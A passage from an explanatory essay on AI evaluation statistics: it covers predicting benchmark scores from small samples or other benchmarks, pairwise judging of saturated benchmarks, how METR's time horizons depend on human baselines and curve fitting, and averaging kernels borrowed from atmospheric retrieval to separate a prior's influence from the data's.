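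A simplified regression shows how such a large error can arise. Suppose the earlier models average 50% with a standard deviation of 7 points, and a score on 50 random questions has a sampling error of about 7 points too. Because the two sources of variation are equal, the best prediction for a model from this population is halfway between its sample score and 50%. This rule is sensible for typical models, but it will predict around 65% for a model whose true accuracy is 80%, an error of about 15 points.

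In this simplified version, asking 200 questions would cut the error from 15 points to 6. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller improvement, from 13.6 points to 11.1, so something else must also be wrong. One likely cause is the weight the regression gives each question. A question that every earlier model failed gets a weight of zero, because it didn't help to tell those models apart. A new model therefore gets no credit for solving it.

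The split between weak and strong models is severe, since it leaves out the 20% of models in between. But Zhang and colleagues also found that errors depend on similarity more generally. They measured how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models with 80% accuracy would agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Nearly all the prediction methods tended to have larger errors on test models with lower average similarity to the reference population, though the plain average did not show this pattern.

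### A correction that survives bad predictions

Zhang and colleagues also tested a method from statistics called augmented inverse propensity weighting. It starts from T's average on random questions and uses the earlier models only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

estimate = T's average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on unseen questions − average prediction on seen questions).

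A regression predicts T's result on each question from the earlier models' results on it. Suppose T answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 70% right. The regression predicts 70% for those questions and 66% for the other 950, which suggests that the sample was easier than the rest. The estimate for all 1,000 questions is 70 − 0.95 × 4, or 66.2%, because the 4-point difference applies to 95% of them.

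If the regression underestimated T by 20 points on every question, both average predictions would fall by 20 points and the estimate wouldn't change. If the predictions were useless, the correction would add only noise or nothing. As the number of random questions grows, the estimate approaches the true score even if the predictions are poor.

This safety comes with a smaller gain. With 50 questions, the method reduced errors relative to the plain average by 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones. For the stronger models, it was better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 questions, the reductions fell to 12% for similar models and 2% for stronger ones. The gain depends on the correlation between predictions and actual results. On a large benchmark, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the error by up to 29% and a correlation of 0.5 by up to 13%, close to what Zhang and colleagues found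 with 50 questions.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, plain averaging with twice as many questions beats every other method for stronger models, but not for similar ones. For stronger models, the plain average with 100 random questions had an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the best method with 50. For similar models, the plain average with 100 had an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 for the regression with 50. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that plain averaging with twice as many questions wins even with similar models. An evaluator who doesn't know how a new model compares with earlier ones would usually do better to spend the money on more random questions.

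### When every answer is correct

Random questions don't help much once a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. An evaluator can instead have a judge compare how models solved the easy problems, as in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*. The judge in that paper was one of the three strongest models in the reference population, so the earlier models supplied both the judge and the comparisons.

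The method turns the judge's choices into a capability estimate in four steps.

1. The judge compares correct solutions from pairs of reference models, whose capabilities are known from harder problems.
2. A regression finds the judge's sensitivity, k, which is how much the log-odds of winning rise with each unit of difference in capability.
3. The judge compares T with each reference model. If T wins 30 of 40 comparisons, the smoothed log-odds are log(31/11), or 1.04. If the reference model has a capability of 1.0 and k is 2, this puts T at 1.0 + 1.04/2, or 1.52.
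4. The method averages these estimates with a prior centred on the mean capability of the reference population. If there are no usable comparisons, T gets that mean.

For the 16 newest models, the mean squared error was 0.26, a typical error of about half a unit, compared with 1.37 when predicting the reference mean for every model. Three methods that needed less computation had errors of 0.86 to 1.01. One used simple features such as length, another used numerical representations of the text, and the third had the judge rate each solution separately.

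The errors of the three cheaper methods rose as test models moved further above the strongest reference model, while the error of pairwise judging didn't rise noticeably. But each reference population was at most one half-year older than the models being tested, which limits how different they could be. When older reference models were used to predict the science capabilities of early-2026 models, the error rose from 0.25 with references from late 2025 to 0.47 with references from early 2025, and to 10.39 with references from 2023. Models two half-years older than the reference population were about as hard to predict as models two half-years newer.

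The method failed most clearly on the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In mathematics, judges from late 2024 underestimated five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units, for a mean squared error of 6.20. The mean squared error for three other models from the same period was 0.24.

The judge's poor estimates came from the comparisons themselves or from how the method converted them into capabilities, not from the prior in step 4. The prior pulls strong models towards the average, but the published averages imply that guessing the reference mean would have had an error of at most 5.5 for these five models. The judge's error was larger, so at least some of its estimates must have been below the reference mean, where the prior pulls them up. Hiding the reasoning reduced the error to 3.37, though with so few models this could be chance.

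More comparisons don't necessarily fix this kind of error. In at least one case, the 2026 mathematics predictions, pairwise judging got worse as the judge saw more problems. A consistent bias in the judge could explain this, because more data reduce the weight of the prior but don't remove the bias. The makeup of the reference population also mattered, and removing its strongest models did more harm than removing its weakest.

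### Predicting whole benchmarks

The same approach can predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats this and predicting a score from a few questions as one problem, and proposes a method that works even if the models haven't all answered the same questions.

The strongest recent case for prediction comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, although only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores were available, or 23.3%. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the rest. It first converts percentages to log-odds and rescales each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then predicts

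score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are two numbers for the model and v₁ and v₂ are two numbers for the benchmark. If T has one known score, one standard deviation above average, BenchPress will predict roughly one standard deviation above average on everything else. With more scores, it can learn that T is, for example, better at coding than at competition mathematics. A penalty keeps the u and v values small, so a model with few scores gets a fairly typical profile.

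Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose this form because the table is nearly rank 2, meaning that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark describe most of its pattern. Using more numbers made predictions of hidden scores worse. In parts of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained 91% to 98% of the variance between models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because those parts are small. The part with the most models has 42 but covers only four benchmarks, and the part with the most benchmarks has 13 but covers only six models. The first factor mostly tracks general capability, and the second separates kinds of task.

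When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. It put 84% of pairs of models in the right order on a benchmark, and 92% of pairs at least five points apart. It may therefore be accurate enough to show roughly where a model stands, but not to rank models with similar scores.

GPT-5.5 did about as well as BenchPress, with a median error of 4.70, when the researchers gave it scores from five similar models without naming any models or benchmarks. With the real names, its error fell to 3.50, lower than BenchPress's. The names let it use what it had learned about the models and benchmarks in training, possibly including some of the scores themselves. An evaluator would find this borrowed information much harder to trace than a table of earlier results.

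### Does it work for new releases?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, using only earlier models as the reference population for each. With one score from the new model, the median error was 9.20 points. It fell to 4.83 with five scores and 2.57 with ten.

The last two figures are too optimistic, because the researchers count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Models in the table have 31 scores on average, so when ten scores are revealed, the median error is only the sixth smallest of the 21 real prediction errors. The same problem affects another of the paper's main results, a median error of 3.93 points after running five benchmarks. The researchers also chose those five by testing them on the same table. The 4.6-point figure is more trustworthy because it includes only hidden scores.

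These results conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues less than they seem to. Several complete benchmark scores measure a new model's ability much more precisely than 50 answers do, and the new models in the BenchPress test didn't have to be stronger than all the earlier ones. A median error can also stay low even if some predictions are far off, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged all the errors.

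The two papers agree that similar models are important. BenchPress became less accurate when the researchers removed the models whose scores most resembled the test model's. In another test, they predicted scores for the newest third of models from three scores each, and the middle third was a better reference population than the oldest third. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model with an unusual profile.

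They therefore built a second tool to help decide when to run a benchmark instead of relying on a prediction. It estimates each prediction's likely error from how much several prediction methods disagree about the score and how well the table supports the prediction. That support includes how many scores the table has for the model and the benchmark, and whether other models and benchmarks closely resemble them. The tool learns from errors on other hidden scores, so it doesn't need to know the true score it is assessing.

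| Predictions kept, most trusted first | Median error |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.83 points |
| 40% | 2.51 points |
| 60% | 3.10 points |
| All | 4.6 points |

An evaluator could accept the most trusted predictions and run only the remaining benchmarks. But the researchers tested this tool by hiding scores at random, not by predicting the scores of new releases from earlier models alone. All the prediction methods learn from the same table, so their predictions could agree and still be wrong about a new kind of model, as the judges from late 2024 were about reasoning models.

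A small random sample of questions can check the prediction without relying on earlier models. Suppose BenchPress predicts 60% on a benchmark and T answers 42 of 50 random questions (84%) correctly. The standard error is about 5 points, so the prediction is almost certainly too low, and the evaluator should run the whole benchmark. If T had answered 31 (62%) correctly, the prediction would be plausible, but a sample of 50 couldn't rule out an error of 10 points.

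## How much of a time horizon comes from the human baseline and the fitting method?

Benchmark predictions estimate each question's difficulty from earlier models' results, while time horizons use human completion times. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each model on software tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long a human professional needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the work, not the time the AI spends, which is usually several times shorter.

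Because the reference is human, an error in the human times can change a model's score even if the model's answers stay the same. The curve-fitting method also affects the score. Until March 2026 it included a prior that METR hadn't intended, and METR has published how much removing that prior changed the results.

### From pass rates to hours

METR's suite for most of 2026 had 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, ranging from one second of human work to more than 20 hours. Alexander Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR sets out the method. If a model has time horizon h, its chance of completing a task of human length t is

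p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is an item response model with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, which METR fixes before fitting the curve.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only 1 hour 11 minutes.

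METR chooses h and β to maximise

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)],

where S is the share of the model's attempts at a task that succeeded. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single task. Each model's fit uses only that model's results. Adding a new AI model to the comparison therefore leaves existing horizons unchanged, unlike in a Bradley-Terry pool.

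To set a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it under timed conditions and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of 1, 2 and 8 hours is 2.5 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 3.7. Nguyen and Fithian explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks (about 66), disproportionately the long ones, and used an expert's estimate instead. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

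### A prior centred on a flat curve

The earlier version of the fit subtracted a penalty for steep slopes. It maximised

C × Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)] − β², with C = 10.

Dividing by C doesn't change which curve is chosen, and it turns the penalty into β²/C. The logarithm of a normal density with mean 0 and variance v is −β²/(2v) plus a constant, so the penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on the slope with mean 0 and variance C/2. At a slope of 0, a model is as likely to complete a 20-hour task as a one-minute task, so the prior was centred on models having no time horizon.

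This prior flattened every curve slightly, which lengthened strong models' horizons and shortened weak models' horizons. This happens because the best-fitting h always makes the curve's average success rate over the tasks equal to the model's actual average, both weighted by w, so flattening the curve turns it around a point somewhere in the middle of the tasks. A strong model's curve is still above 50% at that point and crosses 50% among longer tasks, so flattening moves the crossing to even longer tasks. A weak model's curve has already dropped below 50% by that point, and its crossing moves to shorter tasks.

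Suppose the curves of three invented models turn around a task length of one hour, and the slope falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

| Success rate on one-hour tasks | 50% horizon, slope 0.60 | 50% horizon, slope 0.55 | 80% horizon, slope 0.60 | 80% horizon, slope 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 hours | 4.7 hours | 24 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 6.0 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 30% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 1.0 minute |

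METR saw the same pattern in its real results. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models' horizons less. It tended to raise weak models' 50% horizons, as well as 80% horizons in general.

An evaluator couldn't have calculated the size of these changes from C alone, because the strength of the penalty also depends on how the weights are scaled. METR measured the changes by refitting the curves. Its code still includes the penalty, but C is now 100,000, which makes the penalty too weak to matter.

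### Other ways to draw the curve

Even without the prior, the method assumes that success follows a logistic curve. This curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models sometimes fail tasks that ought to be trivial. A failure where the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it predicted 50%. These unexpected failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which has much the same effect on a strong model as the prior did.

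Barry showed this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the upper end of the fitted curve, so easy tasks strongly influenced where the curve crossed 50%.

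He then tried about ten other methods, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and curves with no fixed formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the methods, he left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

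Sharing a slope is also a kind of prior, since it assumes that success falls off with task length in the same way for each model. It is much better supported than a prior centred on zero, because it improves predictions of unseen results. But it makes a model's horizon depend partly on other AI models' results, which METR's standard method avoids.

When the models share a slope and all attempt the same tasks, a model with a higher weighted success rate always gets a longer horizon. Errors in the human times can therefore change the horizons and the gaps between them, but not the order of the models.

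### Errors in the human times

If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double too, because the formula depends only on the ratio of h to t. A uniform error like this matters to anyone who reads a horizon as a number of hours, but it doesn't affect the ranking or the time it takes for horizons to double.

METR's choices could introduce such errors. Thomas Kwa, who led the original research, wrote for METR that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer than geometric means do. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals METR hired. People already familiar with a project would also be faster, because the professionals came to each task with little context.

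METR also leaves out failed human attempts, explaining that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task may well take that person longer, and using only successful times misses this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

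Barry estimated the size of random errors in task length from tasks that several people had completed and from tasks with both an expert's estimate and a measured time. About 80% of single human times were within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. By the same calculation, 80% of the geometric means of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.6.

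These errors don't fully cancel out over 228 tasks. Suppose two tasks each take 8 hours, but one is listed at 4 hours and the other at 16. The second is then among the longest in the suite, and a model that completes it gets credit for a 16-hour task. The tasks with the longest listed times will include many overestimates, which raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Random errors also tend to lower 80% horizons, because a model that fails a long task listed as short appears to fail at easy work.

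In the first of two corrections, Barry capped all task lengths at 8 hours, since several of the longest tasks probably do take at least that long. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so a few wildly overestimated task lengths can't be the only reason these horizons are long.

The second, called simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX), estimates what the horizon would be without noise by first adding more.

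1. Estimate how much random error the task lengths already contain.
2. Add more error of the same kind, with λ times the existing variance, to 200 copies of the data, and refit the curve to each copy. Repeat for several values of λ.
3. Fit a trend of the form horizon = observed horizon × e^(cλ).
4. Set λ to −1, which corresponds to removing all the error.

If doubling the variance (λ = 1) raises the horizon by 50%, this method assumes that removing the error would divide the horizon by 1.5. For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original 12 hours.

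The correction is very uncertain. In the simulations for Opus 4.6, adding about as much noise as the data already had increased the horizon by between 0% and 150%. Reversing that increase means dividing the horizon by between 1 and 2.5, which reduces it by between 0% and 60%. Barry's overall estimate for the strongest models, a reduction of about 30%, falls within that range. The correction also assumes that the trend continues at lower noise levels, which nobody can observe for these tasks.

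The table shows Opus 4.6's 50% horizon under several of these analyses.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, without the slope penalty | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min |
| Noise correction and same slope | 7 h 51 min |
| Noise correction and private tasks only | 5 h 20 min |

The noise correction changes the same-slope estimate by only 6%, and the two methods then nearly agree. One likely explanation is that noise in the task lengths flattens the curve for Opus 4.6 in particular, and a shared slope already prevents much of that flattening. The effects of a shared slope and noise therefore overlap, so it would be wrong to add the two reductions.

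### Why METR worries more about the tasks

METR thinks that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave horizons inside the published confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty. It computes the intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, to estimate how much a horizon would change with another draw of similar tasks. The intervals often extend by a factor of about two in each direction. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in January 2026, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

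METR's January update is good evidence that the tasks matter this much. METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR had also moved to new software for running the tests, but it attributed most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

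A few long tasks can make a large difference to a model's time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. These high scores may be real, since Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

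Still, staying within such wide intervals is an easy test. The intervals also treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in those times makes the intervals only 14% wider, but widening an interval can't correct a bias. Most of Barry's alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons, so by his measures the published figures for the strongest models were probably too high, though counting failed human attempts would raise them.

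Biases that affect only the strongest models could also distort the trend. Barry's noise correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but lowered Opus 4.6's by more than a third. That reduction is about two thirds of a doubling, or 12 weeks of progress if horizons double every 131 days. It has a small effect on a trend fitted to several years of data, and ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

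Errors that depend on task length matter more over short periods. Suppose experts' times are correct for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for eight-hour tasks. A rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 8 would look like three doublings when only two had happened. Over the full range of METR's tasks, which spans a factor of about 10,000, the same mistake would remove only one doubling in 13. Kwa therefore trusts the long-run trend but accepts that errors in the long tasks could have misled METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. The error could also go in the other direction if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, since this would make long tasks seem shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that with the public data.

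### Is ten times longer always the same step?

METR's formula treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They kept a shared slope but let difficulty follow a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log t),

where α is the AI model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian required only that it never go down. In a second version, they also gave every task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and allowed tasks in the same family to resemble each other.

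They found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is not much harder for an AI model than one that takes 3 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, for example, that the first step raises a model's log-odds of success by 0.3 and the second raises them by 1.4. The first step would raise a 50% chance of success on a task to 57%, while the second would raise a 50% chance to 80%.

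Nguyen and Fithian checked their two versions by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fit. Both versions scored better on all 12 accuracy measures than a straight line with a shared slope. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of those models' new 50% horizons fell outside METR's published 95% intervals, an exception to the rule that reasonable choices keep horizons inside them. All the curves nearly coincided for the strongest models.

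They also found that repeated attempts at a task provide less information than they appear to. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. At its 50% horizon, a model will therefore reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others, rather than have an even chance on each.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the abilities α from their second version, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), a closer match than for their own revised time horizons. METR's numbers may therefore work better as a scale of ability than as literal human times. Human times still set the units, but the spacing between models comes largely from how well the models do across the whole suite.

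This finding depends on the human times for the 2-to-30-minute tasks, which Nguyen and Fithian took as given. If those times are especially noisy, some of the flatness could come from bad measurements. f may also not stay straight beyond 30 hours, so each extension of the suite to longer tasks needs the same check.

### Which humans?

Other evaluators use the same formula with different people. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, applied it to 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of problems that combine mathematics and programming. The site records how long after a problem's publication each user submits a correct answer, and Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest times. The strongest AI models had 50% horizons of roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours.

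These horizons are based on the times of exceptionally fast solvers. If a broader group of strong solvers took twice as long on every problem, the same AI results would give horizons of 5 to 8.6 hours. Holmes and Schmitt chose the fastest solvers because later ones may have started long after publication, and they acknowledge that the times they used are probably shorter than those of strong solvers in general. A direct comparison with METR's horizons would therefore reflect differences in both the tasks and the people timed.

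Readers can allow for such differences only if evaluators describe whom they tested and how. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 human baselines from AI evaluations and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and AI reliably. They also published a checklist of what to report. METR discloses more than the review suggests is typical, including its participants' average experience (about five years), how it combines their times and which tasks rely on estimates. These disclosures allowed outside researchers to reanalyse its results.

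### Longer tasks and human judges

By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the update, METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

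Longer tasks help to estimate the far end of the curve more precisely for strong models. But human times will probably be less reliable for these tasks, since timing several professionals on a task that takes weeks is expensive. Adding more tasks will reduce the uncertainty if the errors in experts' time estimates are independent, but not if experts tend to overestimate long tasks as a group. In that case, METR would need to time people on at least some of the long tasks.

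The update also includes work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America describes a test in which AI models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers, who scored the designs, judged none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks like these, the result depends on human judgment of quality as well as any estimate of human time, so two groups of experts could give the same AI work different scores.

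## How can an estimate be split into the prior's part and the data's part?

Suppose earlier models got about 60% of a benchmark right, so an evaluator expects much the same of a new model, T. A Beta(60, 40) distribution expresses this expectation. It has the same effect as 100 extra questions, 60 of them answered correctly. T then answers 80 of 100 real questions correctly, and the combined estimate of its accuracy is

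(60 + 80) / (100 + 100) = 0.70.

The estimate of 0.70 equals 0.5 × 0.60 (the prior mean) + 0.5 × 0.80 (the data mean), so the prior and the data have equal weight. An evaluator who started from Beta(40, 60), which is just as strong but has a mean of 0.40, would get an estimate of 0.60 from the same data. Lowering the prior mean by 0.20 therefore lowers the estimate by 0.10.

With a Beta(a, b) prior and n questions, the data's weight is n / (n + a + b).

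The estimate alone doesn't reveal these weights. If T had answered 60 of the 100 questions correctly, the estimate would be 0.60 however strong the prior was. To find the data's share, an evaluator has to work out how far the estimate would move if the truth were different. T's observed score is its true accuracy plus sampling noise, so

estimate = 0.60 + 0.5 × (true accuracy − 0.60) + 0.5 × noise.

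If T's true accuracy were 10 points higher, the estimate would be 5 points higher on average. But many AI evaluations estimate several quantities together, and a single weight isn't enough for those. Atmospheric scientists have had this problem for decades and use the averaging kernel to solve it.

### More unknowns than measurements

A satellite measures radiation at a limited number of wavelengths, and the gas at many altitudes affects each measurement. Most satellite instruments therefore can't match the vertical detail of instruments that sample the air directly, as Deeter (2002) explains in *Calculation and Application of MOPITT Averaging Kernels*.

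Rodgers and Connor (2003), in *Intercomparison of remote sounding instruments*, used ten signals from the satellite instrument MOPITT to estimate the amount of carbon monoxide in 13 layers of the atmosphere, each 2 km thick. They also had to estimate the temperature of the ground and how readily the ground gives off heat. With 15 unknowns and ten measurements, infinitely many atmospheres would fit the data equally well.

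A prior makes it possible to choose among them. For MOPITT, the prior came mostly from aircraft measurements, which show the average amount of carbon monoxide at each altitude, how much it varies, and how strongly the amounts at different altitudes vary together. Scientists call the resulting estimate a retrieval.

AI evaluators have the same problem when they predict thousands of answers from 100 or fill in a table of benchmark scores that is three-quarters empty, and they solve it in much the same way.

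### Deriving the averaging kernel

Clive Rodgers set out the standard method in his 2000 textbook, *Inverse Methods for Atmospheric Sounding*. The derivation below follows the versions in Line, Zhang and colleagues (2011), *Information Content of Exoplanetary Transit Spectra*, and Hoffman (2018), *A retrieval strategy for interactive ensemble data assimilation*. It uses these symbols:

- x is the list of true values, and x̂ is the list of estimates.
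- y is the list of measurements, and ε is the noise in them.
- K is a matrix that gives the change in each measurement when each true value rises by one unit.
- xₐ is the list of prior means, and Sₐ is the prior covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each value, and its other entries describe how pairs of values vary together.
- Sₑ is the covariance matrix of the noise.

The derivation has four steps.

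1. Assume that the measurements respond linearly to the truth, so y = Kx + ε.
2. If the prior and the noise both follow normal distributions, the most probable x is the one that minimises (y − Kx)ᵀSₑ⁻¹(y − Kx) + (x − xₐ)ᵀSₐ⁻¹(x − xₐ). The first term penalises a poor fit to the data, and the second penalises distance from the prior.
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives x̂ = xₐ + G(y − Kxₐ), where G = (KᵀSₑ⁻¹K + Sₐ⁻¹)⁻¹KᵀSₑ⁻¹. The matrix G gives the change in each estimate when each measurement rises by one unit.
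4. Replacing y with Kx + ε gives x̂ = xₐ + GK(x − xₐ) + Gε.

The product GK is the averaging kernel, A. In words,

estimate = prior + A(truth − prior) + noise.

This has the same form as the Beta example, with a matrix in place of 0.5. Collecting the terms differently separates the two parts:

estimate = A × truth + (I − A) × prior + noise,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

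The kernel depends on both covariance matrices:

A = (KᵀSₑ⁻¹K + Sₐ⁻¹)⁻¹KᵀSₑ⁻¹K = I − ŜSₐ⁻¹.

Here Ŝ = (KᵀSₑ⁻¹K + Sₐ⁻¹)⁻¹ is the covariance matrix of the uncertainty that remains after the measurement. For one quantity measured directly, the formula reduces to

A = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

With a prior standard deviation of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 5, A is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8.

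Each row of A belongs to one estimate and each column to one true value. In a perfect measurement, A would equal I, and each estimate would depend only on its own true value. In a real retrieval, the row for an altitude usually has a peak near that altitude and smaller values around it. The peaks for MOPITT are about 5 km wide, so its estimate for a 2 km layer is a weighted average of several layers.

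The sum of a row gives the change in an estimate when all the true values rise by one unit together. For MOPITT, the sums are close to 1 from the ground to about 15 km. Higher up, they fall towards zero and the retrieval mostly returns the prior.

### How many quantities did the data determine?

Atmospheric scientists call the trace of A (the sum of its diagonal) the degrees of freedom for signal. It is the number of independent quantities that the data determined. Rodgers and Connor calculated 3.1 for MOPITT's 13 layers, using the instrument's characteristics and expected noise because its flight data weren't yet ready for such an analysis.

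Three degrees of freedom may be enough for some purposes. MOPITT can't determine each layer separately, but it can estimate the total carbon monoxide above a place with an expected error of 2.9%, compared with natural variation of 32%.

The information content, H, measures how much the data reduced the overall uncertainty. In bits, it is

H = ½ log₂(|Sₐ| / |Ŝ|) = −½ log₂|I − A|,

where the vertical bars mean the determinant. For a single quantity, each bit halves the standard deviation. When A is 0.8, the standard deviation falls from 10 to 4.5, which is 1.16 bits.

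In a recent laboratory study, the data came close to determining everything that was estimated. Alalam, Herbin and colleagues (2026), in *Laboratory study of mineral dust optical properties*, suspended desert dust in flowing gas and measured how much light it blocked at different wavelengths. As one step in their analysis, they used these measurements to refine nine numbers describing the sizes of the dust grains: a typical diameter, a spread and a particle count for each of three size groups. The prior came from particle counters, with uncertainties of 20% to 30%.

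The retrieval had 8.07 degrees of freedom for nine parameters. Most of the missing 0.93 came from one parameter, the typical diameter in the middle size group. Making those grains larger changes the light measurements in much the same way as adding more of them, so the data couldn't fully separate the two changes. Readers need the diagonal of the kernel to see which parameter to distrust, because the total alone doesn't show it.

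Degrees of freedom and information content both depend on the prior. In the example with a noise standard deviation of 5, A rises from 0.50 to 0.80 to 0.94 as the prior standard deviation increases from 5 to 10 to 20. An evaluator could therefore make a test look more informative just by claiming to have known less beforehand.

This makes it risky to compare instruments by these numbers. Rodgers and Connor also calculated them for a ground-based spectrometer in New Zealand that measures carbon monoxide from its effect on sunlight. Both it and MOPITT had 12.0 bits, with 2.8 degrees of freedom for the spectrometer and 3.1 for MOPITT. But the two calculations used different priors, and the expected error in the spectrometer's carbon monoxide total was only 0.34%, about an eighth of MOPITT's.

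### Two benchmarks, only one of them run

AI evaluators don't seem to publish averaging kernels, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose earlier models average 50 on both a coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 on each and a correlation of 0.8 between the two. An evaluator runs T only on the coding benchmark, where the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and T scores 70.

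The coding estimate has a weight of 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8, on the difference between T's score and the average:

50 + 0.8 × (70 − 50) = 66.

For mathematics, the covariance of 0.8 × 10 × 10, or 80, takes the place of the 100 on top of the fraction. The weight is 80 / 125, or 0.64:

50 + 0.64 × (70 − 50) = 62.8.

The averaging kernel shows how the two estimates would respond to changes in the truth.

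| | If T's true coding score rises by 1 | If T's true mathematics score rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding estimate | +0.8 | 0 |
| Mathematics estimate | +0.64 | 0 |

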